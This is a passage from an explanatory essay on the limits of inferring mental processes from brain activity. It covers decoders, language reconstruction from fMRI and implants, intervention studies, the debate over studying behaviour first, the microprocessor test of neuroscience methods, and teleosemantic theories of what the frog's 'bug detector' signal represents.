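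| Distinction | Voxels where it was decodable | Voxels that predicted reaction times |
|---|---|---|
| Animate or inanimate, 92 pictures | 11,745 | 6,410 for animate, 0 for inanimate |
| Animate or inanimate, 118 pictures | 8,824 | 2,015 for animate, 0 for inanimate |
| Face or body | 10,661 | 226 for faces, 0 for bodies |
| Human or animal | 4,863 | 0 for either |
| Food or not food | 1,092 | 0 for food, 154 for other objects |

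About 55% of the decodable voxels in one dataset and 23% in the other predicted reaction times for animate objects. This share grew from early to later areas of the ventral stream, the visual pathway along the underside of the brain. Animacy was also decodable in the prefrontal cortex, but the researchers found no evidence that the information there was in a format suited to categorization.

A missing correlation doesn't prove that the brain doesn't use the information. People can tell that a chair is inanimate, so their brains must use some information to do it, but no voxel predicted how long they took. They may look for signs of an animal and answer "inanimate" when they find none, in which case distance from the classifier's boundary would reveal little about their speed. Grootswagers and colleagues make this point, and add that a positive correlation doesn't prove use either, only that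 the information is in a suitable format. An area in the middle of the visual pathway might predict reaction times only because later areas inherit its pattern. Their preprint was titled *Finding decodable information that is read out in behaviour*, and they changed "is" to "can be" in the published title.

Ritchie and colleagues recommend this general approach, in which a psychological model connects the structure of the activity to what people do. They don't think predicting behaviour is enough without such a model. For example, activity in V1 can predict whether someone is experiencing a visual illusion, but this may be because it influences later areas that represent the illusory object.

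### When the whole brain carries the signal

Most studies that decode decisions from neural activity record from only one or a few regions, so they cannot show how unusual those regions are. The International Brain Laboratory addressed this in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (2025). Twelve laboratories trained 139 mice on one task and recorded from 621,733 neurons in 279 brain areas. A striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre for a reward.

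Relatively few brain areas carried signals about what the mouse saw. These signals appeared briefly in the classical visual areas and then spread to parts of the midbrain and hindbrain that also carried signals about its choice. But activity related to the upcoming movement was present almost everywhere, and responses to the reward were also widespread.

Suppose a laboratory records from a single region in this task and can decode which way the mouse is about to turn the wheel. This is hardly evidence that the region helps to make the decision if nearly any region would have given the same result. The signal could be a copy of a decision made elsewhere, preparation for the movement, or the sensation of muscles tensing. To single out the region, the laboratory would have to show how it differs from the others, for example that its signal appears earlier, that its signal persists when the movement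 changes, or that silencing it affects the choice.

Human imaging has the same problem. Weiskopf's *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind* reports that, in the study that identified tasks with 80% accuracy, tasks could also be identified with 30% to 50% accuracy from any one of dozens of cortical regions alone. His essay *What Decoding Can't Do* cites another study that decoded reinforcement (reward and punishment) from 30% of all voxels.

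### Predicting a process without finding it

The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf distinguishes two kinds of reverse inference. In a *predictive* reverse inference, neural activity is a reliable sign that a process is under way. In a *functional* reverse inference, the activity also carries out the process. Doctors use blood tests predictively. A high haemoglobin A1c level, for example, indicates diabetes but doesn't cause it. Similarly, activity in one brain region may reliably indicate a process in another, because one region drives the other or both respond to the same cause.

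Decoders are built for prediction. Hebart and Baker (2017), in *Deconstructing multivariate decoding for the study of brain function*, trace some of the confusion to the method's mixed origins, in practical prediction on the one hand and traditional brain mapping on the other. Researchers who want a brain map often look at the classifier's weights and assume that heavily weighted voxels are doing the work. A simple invented case shows why this can be wrong. Suppose voxel A contains a signal about the task plus some noise, and voxel B contains only the same noise:

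A = signal + noise

B = noise

A − B = signal

The best classifier gives voxel A a weight of 1 and voxel B a weight of −1. Voxel B contains no information about the task by itself, but subtracting it cancels the noise in A. Weiskopf cites a published example in which the uninformative region gets twice the weight of the informative one.

The weights can also be unstable. In one study that Weiskopf describes, researchers varied a setting that controls how simple the weights have to be. The setting with the best accuracy, about 72%, gave weight maps that did not resemble each other at all when the researchers repeated the training. As the maps became more reproducible, accuracy fell towards 50%. A classifier also gives no information about causes. It can "predict" a stimulus from the brain activity that the stimulus produced, so it may predict in the opposite direction to causation.

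Weiskopf criticises a defence of decoding by Del Pinal and Nathan, who argue in later work that using patterns of activity avoids the old problems of reverse inference. In a single experiment, a researcher can train a classifier on two known processes and then see which one a disputed task resembles, without assuming that any region has a single function. Weiskopf thinks this relies on the principle that if a decoder can distinguish two tasks, they involve different cognitive processes. The principle is false if the tasks differ in some irrelevant way. For instance, if people press different buttons in each task, activity in the motor cortex may be enough to tell the tasks apart.

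He also gives an example where the old problem returns. André Knops and colleagues trained a classifier to tell leftward from rightward eye movements using parietal activity, with about 70% accuracy. They then applied it to people doing mental arithmetic, with "right" standing for addition and "left" for subtraction. It was correct about 55% of the time overall, with 61% accuracy for addition and 49% for subtraction. They concluded that the region contributes to both eye movements and arithmetic. If so, the same pattern can mean either one, and the researcher has to know the task to tell which.

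The accuracy of a prediction matters as much as its interpretation. In another study, researchers predicted whether people would choose to add or subtract, four seconds before the people were aware of deciding, and took this as evidence of an unconscious intention. Their accuracy was 59%. If the two choices were equally common and equally predictable, that is a Bayes factor of about 1.4, which is weak evidence even if the result is statistically significant, as with the Z-scores in the dispute about pain.

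Weiskopf's argument does not rule out predictive reverse inference. He describes a decoder from Tor Wager's group that distinguished painful from non-painful heat with 93% sensitivity and 93% specificity. That gives a Bayes factor of about 13, which is strong evidence on Jeffreys's scale, whether or not the weighted voxels produce the pain. This figure applies to volunteers receiving heat and may be quite different for someone who is grieving or itching. A doctor who wants to detect consciousness in an unresponsive patient also needs a reliable sign of it more than a theory of how the brain produces it.

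Del Pinal and Nathan may not need more than this either. Weiskopf acknowledges that they seem interested in which processes a task engages, not how the brain carries them out. For that purpose, their method can work if the training tasks isolate the processes and the new task resembles the training tasks in the relevant respects. Good design can help, for example by swapping the buttons between tasks. Weiskopf's examples show that decoders can succeed for the wrong reasons, but he admits that nobody knows how often they do.

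### Decoding language

The decoders closest to the popular idea of mind reading produce sentences. Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues described one in *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* (2023). Three people each listened to 16 hours of stories in an fMRI scanner. For each person, the researchers trained a model to predict the brain's response to any sequence of words.

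To decode a new scan, the decoder used a language model to propose many possible continuations of a sentence, used a brain model to predict the brain response to each, and kept the continuations whose predicted responses best matched the recording. This method applies Bayes' theorem. The language model supplies the prior, which is how likely a phrase is in English, and the brain model supplies the probability of the activity given the phrase.

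The decoder recovered the gist of what people heard, but seldom the exact words. When a speaker said that she didn't have her driver's license yet, it produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet." Its output matched the meaning of the original better than chance at 72% to 82% of time points, but its word error rate was over 90%. The decoder also worked, though less well, when people imagined telling a story or watched silent films.

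Decoders trained on other people's brain activity performed barely above chance. People could also defeat a decoder trained on their own by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story from the one they were listening to.

Later work has weakened both limits. In *Semantic language decoding across participants and stimulus modalities* (2025), Tang and Huth trained decoders on some people and transferred them to others by matching their brain responses to the same material. The new person needed only about an hour in the scanner and could spend it watching silent films. The decoder's output was related in meaning to the stories they later heard, though it was less accurate than the output of a decoder trained on the person's own data.

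Implanted electrodes allow much finer decoding. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025), Erin Kunz and colleagues decoded sentences that people with severe speech and movement impairments imagined saying. The four participants had electrodes in the motor cortex, and accuracy reached up to 74% with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. The system also picked up some inner speech that participants had not been asked to produce, such as silent counting. To protect privacy, the researchers added a password that the user had to think before decoding would start, which the system recognized over 98% of the time. Training the decoder still requires the user's cooperation, but it is less clear that every later use does.

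These systems recover content much better than methods based on a single region. But their training data already include the setting, because the researchers label the activity according to which story is playing or which sentence is on the screen at each moment. The 2023 decoder is also built on the assumption that there is some language-like content to find, so it would still produce English sentences if someone in the scanner were thinking about a chess position.

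The decoder's output also doesn't show which mental process was involved. The 2023 decoder could produce similar text whether someone heard a story, imagined it or saw it acted out. The researchers knew which of these the person was doing because they had set the task.

### What interventions add

The most direct way to find out whether the brain uses some information is to change that information. If silencing a region removes a signal and the animal then makes more mistakes, the behaviour probably depends on that region in some way. A decoder alone cannot show this. But Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that showing that a component matters does not show what it does.

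An intervention can fail to reveal that neural activity is used. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that had to wait before making a movement. Activity in a frontal motor area on both sides of the brain showed which movement was coming. When the researchers briefly silenced one side during the wait, its activity was disrupted but quickly returned to normal. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the wait was over. Each side could restore the other, so someone who had silenced only one might have concluded that its activity during the wait didn't matter.

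Researchers can also wrongly conclude that a brain area is essential to a behavior because silencing the area disrupts the behavior. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Otchy and colleagues studied zebra finches, whose males learn a complex courtship song. When they suddenly silenced an area called Nif, the song broke down immediately. But when they destroyed Nif permanently, the birds recovered their song within days.

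The recordings suggest that the song recovered because HVC, a region that controls song, adjusted to the loss of signals from Nif, rather than because another area learned to do Nif's job. The sudden loss of that input disrupted HVC's own activity. After the permanent damage, HVC's activity returned to normal over the same few days as the song, so HVC apparently did not need Nif to produce it. The same paper reports a similar discrepancy in rats, which could not perform a learned movement when the researchers suddenly inactivated the motor cortex, although rats recover the skill after permanent damage there.

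Permanent damage isn't always the better test, because a brain that has had weeks to recover may do the task in a new way. Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers first state what operation they think a region performs, then predict which later signals should change when they disturb the region and which should not. In the finches, recording from HVC let researchers distinguish between two explanations that they could not tell apart using the song alone.

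## The argument that behaviour must be understood first

The finch researchers could measure the behaviour well, by comparing the song from one day to the next, but needed to know more about the neurons. Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, think the field usually has the opposite problem. New tools let researchers record from neurons and switch them on or off with great precision, but many papers treat behaviour as "a hasty add-on". Krakauer and colleagues argue that researchers should usually work out what an animal is doing, and by what procedure, before looking for the neurons responsible.

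### The steps of the argument

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. One pattern of neural activity can serve several behaviours, and one behaviour can arise from several patterns.
2. Recordings show which activity accompanies a behaviour, and interventions show which activity causes it. Neither shows what procedure the brain is carrying out.
3. A recording contains far more patterns than anyone can follow up. To choose the ones that matter, a researcher needs a hypothesis about what the agent is doing.
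4. Good hypotheses of this kind come from detailed study of the behaviour itself.
5. So researchers should usually study the behaviour first and its neural basis afterwards.

John Krakauer, a neurologist at Johns Hopkins University, illustrated the first premise in *EP 339 John Krakauer on Why Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (Rutt, 2026). The same neuron in the motor cortex may fire when you move a finger, make a fist or move your whole arm, so its firing alone does not show which movement you are making.

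As an example of the second premise, a researcher might find that silencing a circuit stops an animal from reaching for food, and then write that the circuit "underlies" reaching or is "involved in" it. Krakauer and colleagues call such words filler verbs, because they restate the causal result as if it were an explanation. A real explanation would help someone program a robot to reach, and the silencing result does not.

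Flocking birds illustrate the next two premises. Computer simulations can reproduce a flock by having each bird follow a few simple rules, such as steering towards the average heading of its neighbours. People found such rules by watching flocks and testing their guesses in simulations, and could not have found them by dissecting a bird.

Krakauer and colleagues say that behavioural work should come first "in most cases" and "for the most part", so a few discoveries in which neural work came first would not refute their conclusion. They still want interventions as tests of cause and effect.

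The second premise is open to dispute, because some people count control as a form of understanding. In *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, Gurushankar and Grover (2021) propose a formal test for whether you have reverse engineered a circuit. You pass if you can use a short description of the circuit, instead of trying everything, to name the smallest set of changes that would make it behave in some desired way. (They also prove that, under certain assumptions, no general method can pass this test for every system.) By this standard, skilled intervention does demonstrate understanding. But the short description would have to capture a good deal about how the circuit works, and someone has to specify the desired behaviour, so much of the argument still holds. The test mainly shows that Krakauer and colleagues' complaint applies to crude interventions,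 such as silencing a region and reporting that the behaviour stopped.

### Marr's three levels

The distinction between a procedure and its causes comes largely from David Marr, who studied vision and thought that researchers could understand a complex system at three levels:

- The *computational* level is the problem that the system solves, and why it needs solving.
- The *algorithmic* level is the procedure, or series of steps, by which it solves the problem.
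- The *implementation* level is the physical parts that carry out the steps.

Marr wrote that trying to understand perception by studying only neurons is like trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers. In this comparison, flying is the problem, flapping the wings is the procedure, and feathers are among the parts. Bats fly without feathers, and ostriches cannot fly despite having them. Someone who knows that birds fly by flapping their wings can ask what feathers contribute to a wing, but someone who has only an ostrich feather has little reason to think of flight.

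Many reverse inferences skip the middle level. They go from activity in a piece of tissue to a label such as "reward" or "language", with no account of the steps by which the tissue might produce the labelled function.

Before Marr set out the three levels, he tried to work out how people learn from errors in their movements from the circuitry of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. Later researchers made considerable progress with this approach. Behavioural experiments then showed that people adapting to a disturbance of their movements combine several kinds of learning, including learning from reward and deliberate strategies. The combined effect can look like learning from errors alone. The case is awkward for both sides of the argument, because starting from the circuit led researchers to a real mechanism, but only careful study of behaviour revealed that it was one of several.

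### Owls, fish and mirror neurons

Barn owls can locate a sound in complete darkness. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right, so an owl could locate it by comparing the arrival times. In 1948, the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed a way to do this using delay lines, which hold up the signal from each ear by different amounts, and coincidence detectors, which respond only when signals from both ears arrive together. If the sound reaches the left ear 100 microseconds early, the two signals meet at the detector whose left-hand line is 100 microseconds slower. The detector that responds therefore indicates where the sound came from.

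Experiments on owls largely confirmed this proposal. Krakauer and colleagues doubt that anyone would have understood the owl's circuit so well without Jeffress's theory. They are probably right, because without it researchers would have had little reason to measure how fibre length gradually increases.

Gerbils solve the same problem by a different procedure, with different circuits. This supports the first premise, but it also shows the limits of behavioural evidence. Both animals can tell left from right, so someone who had only watched them could easily have assumed that they do it the same way. Researchers needed neural evidence to find the difference. Krakauer accepts this, and told Rutt that a behavioural analysis can supply the candidate procedures and that neural data can then "break the tie" between them.

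Research on weakly electric fish shows how experimenters can be wrong about what an animal is doing. These fish generate an electric field and find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in it. For years, experimenters usually distorted the field across the fish's whole body. But prey distorts only a small part of the field, and the fish were treating these wide signals as communication from other fish. Researchers realised this only after they tracked hunting fish in three dimensions and calculated the signals that prey would produce. When they then applied distortions to small areas, they found a filtering system in the hindbrain that processed the two kinds of signal differently.

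Anyone who had taken the earlier recordings to show how a fish detects prey would have been wrong about the task, however good the recordings were. This happened in a field that already paid close attention to behaviour, so studying behaviour first does not always prevent such errors. It helps to have an independent sign of what the animal takes a stimulus to be. Young zebrafish, for instance, turn their eyes inward only when they hunt. If a fish does this when shown artificial prey on a screen, that is good evidence that it is treating the image as prey.

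The case of mirror neurons is closest to the reverse inferences in brain imaging. These cells, which researchers first found in the premotor cortex of monkeys, fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees someone else perform it. The popular interpretation ran like this:

1. When a monkey picks up an apple, certain neurons carry information about its intention.
2. The same neurons fire when it watches another monkey pick up an apple.
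3. So the watching monkey understands the other's intention.

Krakauer and colleagues object that nobody had tested separately whether the watching monkey understood anything. The experimenters used behaviour to make the neurons fire, but that behaviour could not show whether the monkey understood. A better experiment would test for understanding and check whether the neurons fired differently when it was absent. Without that test, the firing could reflect something simpler, such as a learned association between seeing a movement and making it. Krakauer and colleagues add that the evidence from patients does not support a role for mirror neurons in understanding actions.

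They also accuse this research of the mereological fallacy, which is attributing to a part something that is true only of the whole. Only the monkey, not its neurons, can understand or fail to understand. This criticism is less important, because a researcher could rephrase the claim as "these neurons help the monkey to understand" and would still need evidence that the monkey understands. In 2026, Krakauer said that mirror neurons had gone out of favour.

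### A chip that runs video games

These methods are hard to check on a brain because nobody knows the right answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried them on the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that people already understand. This chip, or a nearly identical version, ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and an early Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed the connections among its 3,510 transistors, which act as switches. The reconstruction was good enough to run real games in simulation, so Jonas and Kording could record every transistor at every moment.

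The chip's three "behaviours" were Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, each run for ten seconds. Engineering students learn that such a chip repeatedly reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out. They also learn that groups of transistors form simple circuits, such as adders, which make up larger modules. If the methods of neuroscience worked, they should have produced something like this description.

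Jonas and Kording first damaged the chip one transistor at a time, by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each game still got as far as drawing its first picture. Damaging any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all the games from getting that far. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two of the games, and 186 were necessary for only one. The rest, about 45%, made no difference. In a brain, the 186 might pass for specialized parts, and Jonas and Kording joke that there could be a Donkey Kong transistor. But these transistors aren't specialized for any game. They do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers. The result would be unlikely to carry over to other games.

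Jonas and Kording next examined tuning, because neuroscientists often describe a neuron by what makes it fire most. They treated each switch from off to on as a "spike" and compared every transistor's spike rate with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. The researchers display five of these, and they know from the chip's design that none is directly related to pixel brightness. The tuning probably reflects differences between stages of the game. Pooling data from different tasks can mislead researchers in the same way.

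They also used dimensionality reduction to look for a few underlying signals that could together account for the activity of all the transistors. For Space Invaders, they chose six signals because that number gave the most interpretable results, and compared these with 25 signals in the chip whose purpose they knew. Two of the six followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it. These matches were correct, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information, and the researchers could make them only because they already knew what the 25 signals did.

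Other methods had mixed results. An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, although physically there is only one. Average activity in different parts of the chip had rhythms like those of a brain, but these rhythms were by-products of the computation. A statistical test for influence between parts of the chip correctly found that the registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds results. In Pitfall, it missed the influence in the other direction.

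Researchers who know the right answer can tell when a method only appears to succeed. If a neuron's firing followed the brightness of an image, most researchers would call it a visual neuron, and they might never find out if the label were wrong. With the chip, Jonas and Kording could check each label. In principle, researchers could use the same approach to estimate how often a method produces a convincing result when the label is false, a rate that informal reverse inferences leave out.

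Krakauer and colleagues cite the study in support of their argument, but object that nobody was playing the games and that ten seconds of a chip running by itself is hardly behaviour. Jonas and Kording acknowledge much of this. Their simulator was too slow for anyone to play, lacked the hardware for a joystick and covered only the start-up of each game. Krakauer and colleagues think that a recording of an entire game would have been no more useful without a hypothesis. They say that an engineer who wanted to copy the machine would first study how objects move on the screen, how the score changes and what the joystick does, and then ask how the chip meets these requirements.

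This is plausible, but the study did not test it, and it would work better for some parts of the chip than for others. A game that keeps score has to add, which is a good reason to look for an adder. Jonas and Kording say that they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them. But the cycle of reading, decoding and carrying out instructions would be hard to infer from any one game, because a chip with a completely different design could run the same game. The behaviour on the screen depends mainly on the program, and this chip can run many programs.

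The comparison between processors and brains has limits too. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows whether a brain has a neat hierarchy of modules like a processor's. If it doesn't, recovering such a hierarchy is the wrong test of success. Jonas and Kording also advise caution about generalizing from chips to brains, though they see little reason to expect the methods they tested to be more meaningful on a brain. Their study shows that standard methods can give orderly and misleading results even with perfect data, but not how often this happens in neuroscience.

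### Starting from the brain

The neuroscientist György Buzsáki would instead start with patterns of brain activity and build a new vocabulary for behaviour from them. In *The Brain–Cognitive Behavior Problem* (2020), he argues that neuroscientists inherited words such as "attention", "emotion" and "will" from philosophy and psychology, and have been searching for a place in the brain for each one. There is little guarantee that the brain divides its work in this way.

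His imaginary example is a scan for "greediness". Suppose researchers find three brain regions that are active when people behave greedily, and rule out every technical problem. Other researchers could still say that the task measured stinginess or selfishness, and the scans could not show who was right. *How far neuroscience is from understanding brains* similarly objects that psychologists devised their concepts to link behaviour to social and environmental conditions, not to explain how neurons produce it.

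He also gives a real example from research on the theta rhythm, a regular oscillation in the hippocampus. Buzsáki's mentor, Endre Grastyán, studied cats and thought theta accompanied the orienting response, in which an animal turns its attention to something new. Cornelius Vanderwolf studied rats and thought it accompanied voluntary movement. So one read the rhythm as a sign of perception and the other as a sign of action.

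Buzsáki blames the dispute over theta on the borrowed vocabulary, but it could equally support Krakauer's view that behaviour must be understood first. An animal that orients to a sound often moves as well, so observing when theta occurs may not show whether it reflects attention or movement. The obvious next step is to analyse behaviour, looking for situations in which the animal pays attention without moving or moves without paying special attention.

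Place cells are a better example for Buzsáki's side. In 1971, John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported that some neurons in the hippocampus of freely moving rats fired when the rat was in a particular place. They discovered this through recordings, before anyone had worked out how rats find their way around, so detailed behavioural analysis does not always have to come first. But the researchers also had to know where the rat was, because from the recordings alone they could have seen only that some neurons fired at certain moments.

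David Poeppel, one of Krakauer's co-authors, replied to Buzsáki with Federico Adolfi in *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware* (Poeppel and Adolfi, 2020). They argue that Buzsáki chose easy targets. "Greed" is an everyday word, but researchers who study language work with units such as syllables and distinctive features of speech sounds, and they have a great deal of evidence for these units besides brain recordings.

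Poeppel and Adolfi also doubt that anyone really starts from the brain alone. Hardly anyone would measure the lengths of the fibres that carry signals to certain neurons in an owl without already knowing that owls locate sounds in the dark, although a researcher could in theory notice that the lengths vary systematically and then ask what the arrangement is for. Buzsáki's work on sharp wave ripples, brief bursts of activity in the hippocampus, began with a detailed description of the physiology. But he explains what the ripples do in terms of searching past memories and predicting possible futures, which are ideas from psychology. Even so, Poeppel and Adolfi say it would be "factually incorrect" to claim that his approach doesn't work.

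Nau and colleagues find weaknesses in both approaches. Researchers who start from the brain have to match its patterns to endless possible events and actions, and there is probably no unique solution. Researchers who start from psychological concepts design their tasks around those concepts, so their data can rarely show that a concept needs replacing. *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping* suggests that the psychological categories, the neural ones or both may have to change. Biologists once classified whales as fish because they live in water, and had to revise the category when it didn't fit the tree of life.

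### Behaviour needs interpreting too

The fourth premise faces a more direct challenge from Poldrack's warning that reverse inference from behaviour has the same limits as reverse inference from brain activity. If two procedures make an animal equally likely to turn towards a sound, seeing it turn gives a Bayes factor of 1, so it doesn't favour either one. Nau and colleagues add that researchers only assume that a task engages a particular mental process, even when they have named the task after it.

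Good experiments can overcome this problem, as one of Krakauer's studies shows. Loss of dopamine tends to make people with Parkinson's disease move slowly, but that does not explain why they choose a slower speed. They might slow down because they would be inaccurate at a normal speed. Pietro Mazzoni, Anna Hristova and Krakauer tested this with a movement task. They concluded that the patients had less implicit motivation to move fast, as if they were more averse to the effort, and that inaccuracy was not the reason. Other researchers later found neurons in the dorsal striatum of mice whose activity followed the vigour of movement, and suppressing those neurons made movements less vigorous.

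Both explanations fit the slowness, but the experiment could distinguish them because they predicted different results. A neural recording can be just as informative if the explanations predict different activity, as they did for the owls and gerbils. Behaviour therefore has no special status as evidence, and the fourth premise is too strong if it means that good hypotheses come *only* from behaviour. The third premise is harder to give up, because a label such as "hunting" or "understanding an intention" describes what the agent is doing. A researcher who wants to apply that label to neural activity has to find out whether the agent is doing it. The researcher can do this after the recording, but must do it before settling on the label.

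Krakauer's recent statements fit this weaker version. He told Rutt that a connectome, a complete map of an animal's neural connections, is a valuable library to consult once you have a hypothesis. He objects to reading it "like reading tea leaves". Biologists have had such a map for the roundworm *C. elegans* for decades and still cannot fully explain the worm's behaviour. He said "maybe" to the idea that someone might get a hypothesis from the map itself, though he was not fully convinced.

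He also made a stronger claim, which goes well beyond the order of research, about what neuroscience can ever explain. A diagram of a few neurons shows why your leg jerks when a doctor taps your knee, but he doubts that any such diagram will show why you understand the word "justice". Some philosophers reject the view of explanation behind this claim. Molina Marchese (2026) argues that mechanistic explanations are reductive after all, and that mechanistic explanations of the mind reduce it to brain states. The advice to study behaviour first does not depend on who is right. Even if understanding a word is nothing more than a brain state, researchers need some way to tell when a person understands the word in order to find out which state it is.

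Krakauer also described large AI models as a "new creature" that researchers can study with the methods of both psychology and neuroscience. His 2017 argument would need some adjustment to fit them, because it defines behaviour as responses that matter in the animal's natural life. This is why the electric fish researchers had to watch fish hunt. An AI model has no natural habitat, and the closest equivalent may be the task its developers trained it to do.

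## What makes a signal about one thing and not another

A researcher can know what an animal is doing and still not know what one of its neural signals is about. A frog that snaps at a passing fly is hunting. If a certain cell in its eye fires just before each snap, the firing could mean that there is a fly, that there is food, or only that something small and dark is moving. A researcher could predict the snap using any of these readings, and philosophers of mind have spent decades on what would make one of them correct.

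### The frog's "bug perceivers"

*What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959) reports an experiment on frog vision. A frog will starve surrounded by food that doesn't move, but it will leap at any object the size of an insect or worm that moves like one. Earlier researchers had tested frogs' eyes with small spots of light and found cells that responded when the light came on, when it went off, or both. Lettvin and colleagues thought that this choice of stimulus could mislead. They compared the eye to a man who watches the clouds and reports to a weather station in code. Someone who can see the same part of the sky can soon work out the code, but flashing lights at the man would reveal nothing about it.

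"What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain" describes recordings from single fibres of the optic nerve, made while frogs were shown a wide range of objects. The frog faced the inside of a grey metal hemisphere, and the researchers moved objects across it with magnets. They found four main kinds of fibre, and the kind they found most remarkable were those they called convexity detectors. These fibres responded when a small dark object entered their part of the visual field, and kept responding if it stopped there. They did not respond to changes in the general lighting or to the straight edge of a large dark square, but they did respond if a corner of the square came first.

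In one test, the researchers waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the frog, and the fibre did not respond. It responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not at all when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together. They were tempted to call these cells "bug perceivers".

Philosophers usually simplify the case by treating the cell's firing as the direct trigger for the snap. In a real frog, all four kinds of fibre run to a part of the brain called the optic tectum, where other cells process their signals.

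### Why correlation does not choose

In the frog's pond, most small dark moving things are flies or other insects, and most of these are food. The cell's firing is therefore evidence of a fly, of food and of a small dark moving thing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cell fires 100 times in a day: 90 times at flies, 6 at other edible insects and 4 at drifting seeds. Given that it has fired, the probability of a fly is 90%, of food 96%, and of a small dark moving thing 100%.

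Correlation is not enough to determine what a signal is about. The cell's firing correlates equally well with a small dark moving thing, with "a fly, another insect or a seed", and with a certain pattern of light on the retina. If a signal were about whatever it correlates with best, it would always be about something broad enough to cover everything that sets off the cell, so no firing could count as an error.

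The simplest causal theory of content, that a state represents whatever causes it, has the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and believes that it is a cat. If her belief represents whatever causes beliefs of that type, it must mean "a cat or a small fox", so she has made no mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem because the content becomes a list joined by "or".

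Experiments can separate the candidates to some extent. If the cell fires at a black disc and not at a motionless fly, then being a fly is neither necessary nor sufficient to make it fire. This shows what causes the firing, but not whether firing at the disc is a mistake. Bergman mentions a stray BB pellet, which might well trigger the same state in the frog. If the firing means "food", the frog has misperceived the pellet. But the frog has perceived it correctly if the firing means "small dark moving thing", even though the pellet isn't food. To choose between these interpretations, we need a standard of correctness as well as a list of causes.

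### Four theories of content

The philosophers Fred Dretske, Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and Nicholas Shea base the standard for what a signal is about on biological function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped ancestral animals survive and so explains why animals have hearts. A damaged heart still has this function even if it can no longer perform it. Functions therefore allow for failure, which correlations do not. The four disagree about which function matters.

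Dretske says a state indicates a condition if, under normal background circumstances, the state never occurs without the condition. Indication therefore can't explain how a representation can be false, so he proposes that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating, and misrepresents when it fails to perform that function.

Dretske himself saw a difficulty with this in certain ocean bacteria, which contain tiny magnets that pull them down towards the low-oxygen mud where they thrive. An experimenter with a bar magnet can lead them up to their deaths. This is an error if the magnets' function is to indicate low oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, and both descriptions seem fair. We can likewise describe the function of the frog's cell as indicating food or as indicating small dark moving things. Dretske's first solution was to require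 that the animal be able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing. That would exclude a cell whose responses are innate, and he later seems to have dropped learning as a general requirement.

**Millikan** looks at how the signal is used. On her view, every representation passes from a producer to a consumer, the system that acts on it. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving helps them only if there is danger nearby, so the splash means "danger here, now", even if many splashes are false alarms. In the frog, the consumer is the system that controls snapping, and its job is to feed the frog. In the past, snapping fed frogs, and so helped to preserve this system, only when there was food where the frog snapped. The firing therefore means "frog food here, now", and firing at a pellet is an error.

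Critics object that this makes the content too specific. A frog doesn't benefit from eating an infected fly, or from eating a healthy one while a crow is standing nearby, so perhaps the firing should mean "uninfected food with no crow around". Millikan replies that the frog's visual system isn't sensitive to information about infections and crows, so it can't have the function of producing a signal with that meaning.

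Neander thinks this sensitivity determines the content. For her, a sensory state represents whatever the sensory system has the function of responding to, and a system can respond only to something that affects it. Evolution favoured frogs whose eyes responded to small dark moving things, because these were often nutritious. But nutritional value has no effect on a frog's eye, so evolution cannot have favoured eyes that responded to it. The firing therefore means "small dark moving thing here".

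On this account, the frog does not misrepresent the pellet. But a frog with damage to the thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs, and its visual state then misrepresents what is there. Neander also has to explain why the firing isn't about the light that reaches the retina, since the light affects the eye more directly than the fly does. She answers that evolution favoured responding to the light only as a means of responding to the object.

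Shea asks what explains an animal's success. His theory relies on *task functions*, and Egan (2020) quotes Shea's definition of them in *Content is pragmatic*. Roughly, an outcome is a task function of a system if the system produces it from a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances, and if evolution, learning or the animal's own survival has reinforced it. Deliberate design can take the place of reinforcement. In a reply to critics, Shea suggests that task functions make some outputs count as successes in many central cases in cognitive science.

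Getting food is one of the frog's task functions. The cell's correlation with small dark things helps explain how frogs get food only if we add that small dark things are usually nutritious. Its correlation with nutritious flying objects explains this without the extra fact. Shea therefore concludes that the firing represents a nutritious flying object. Firing in response to a pellet is then an error, which explains why the frog fails to get food.

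The difference between Neander and Millikan is clearest in a story by Paul Pietroski about imaginary animals called kimu. A mutation gives some kimu an inner state that red things cause, and they enjoy being in it. Each morning they climb a hill to see something red, and so avoid the predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it keeps them away from these predators. The state represents red on Neander's theory and the absence of predators on Millikan's, although a kimu might not recognize a predator in front of it and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this result. She argues that an animal can represent properties that don't cause its representations, as when a tortoise detects food although nutritional value is invisible.

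### One cell in two animals

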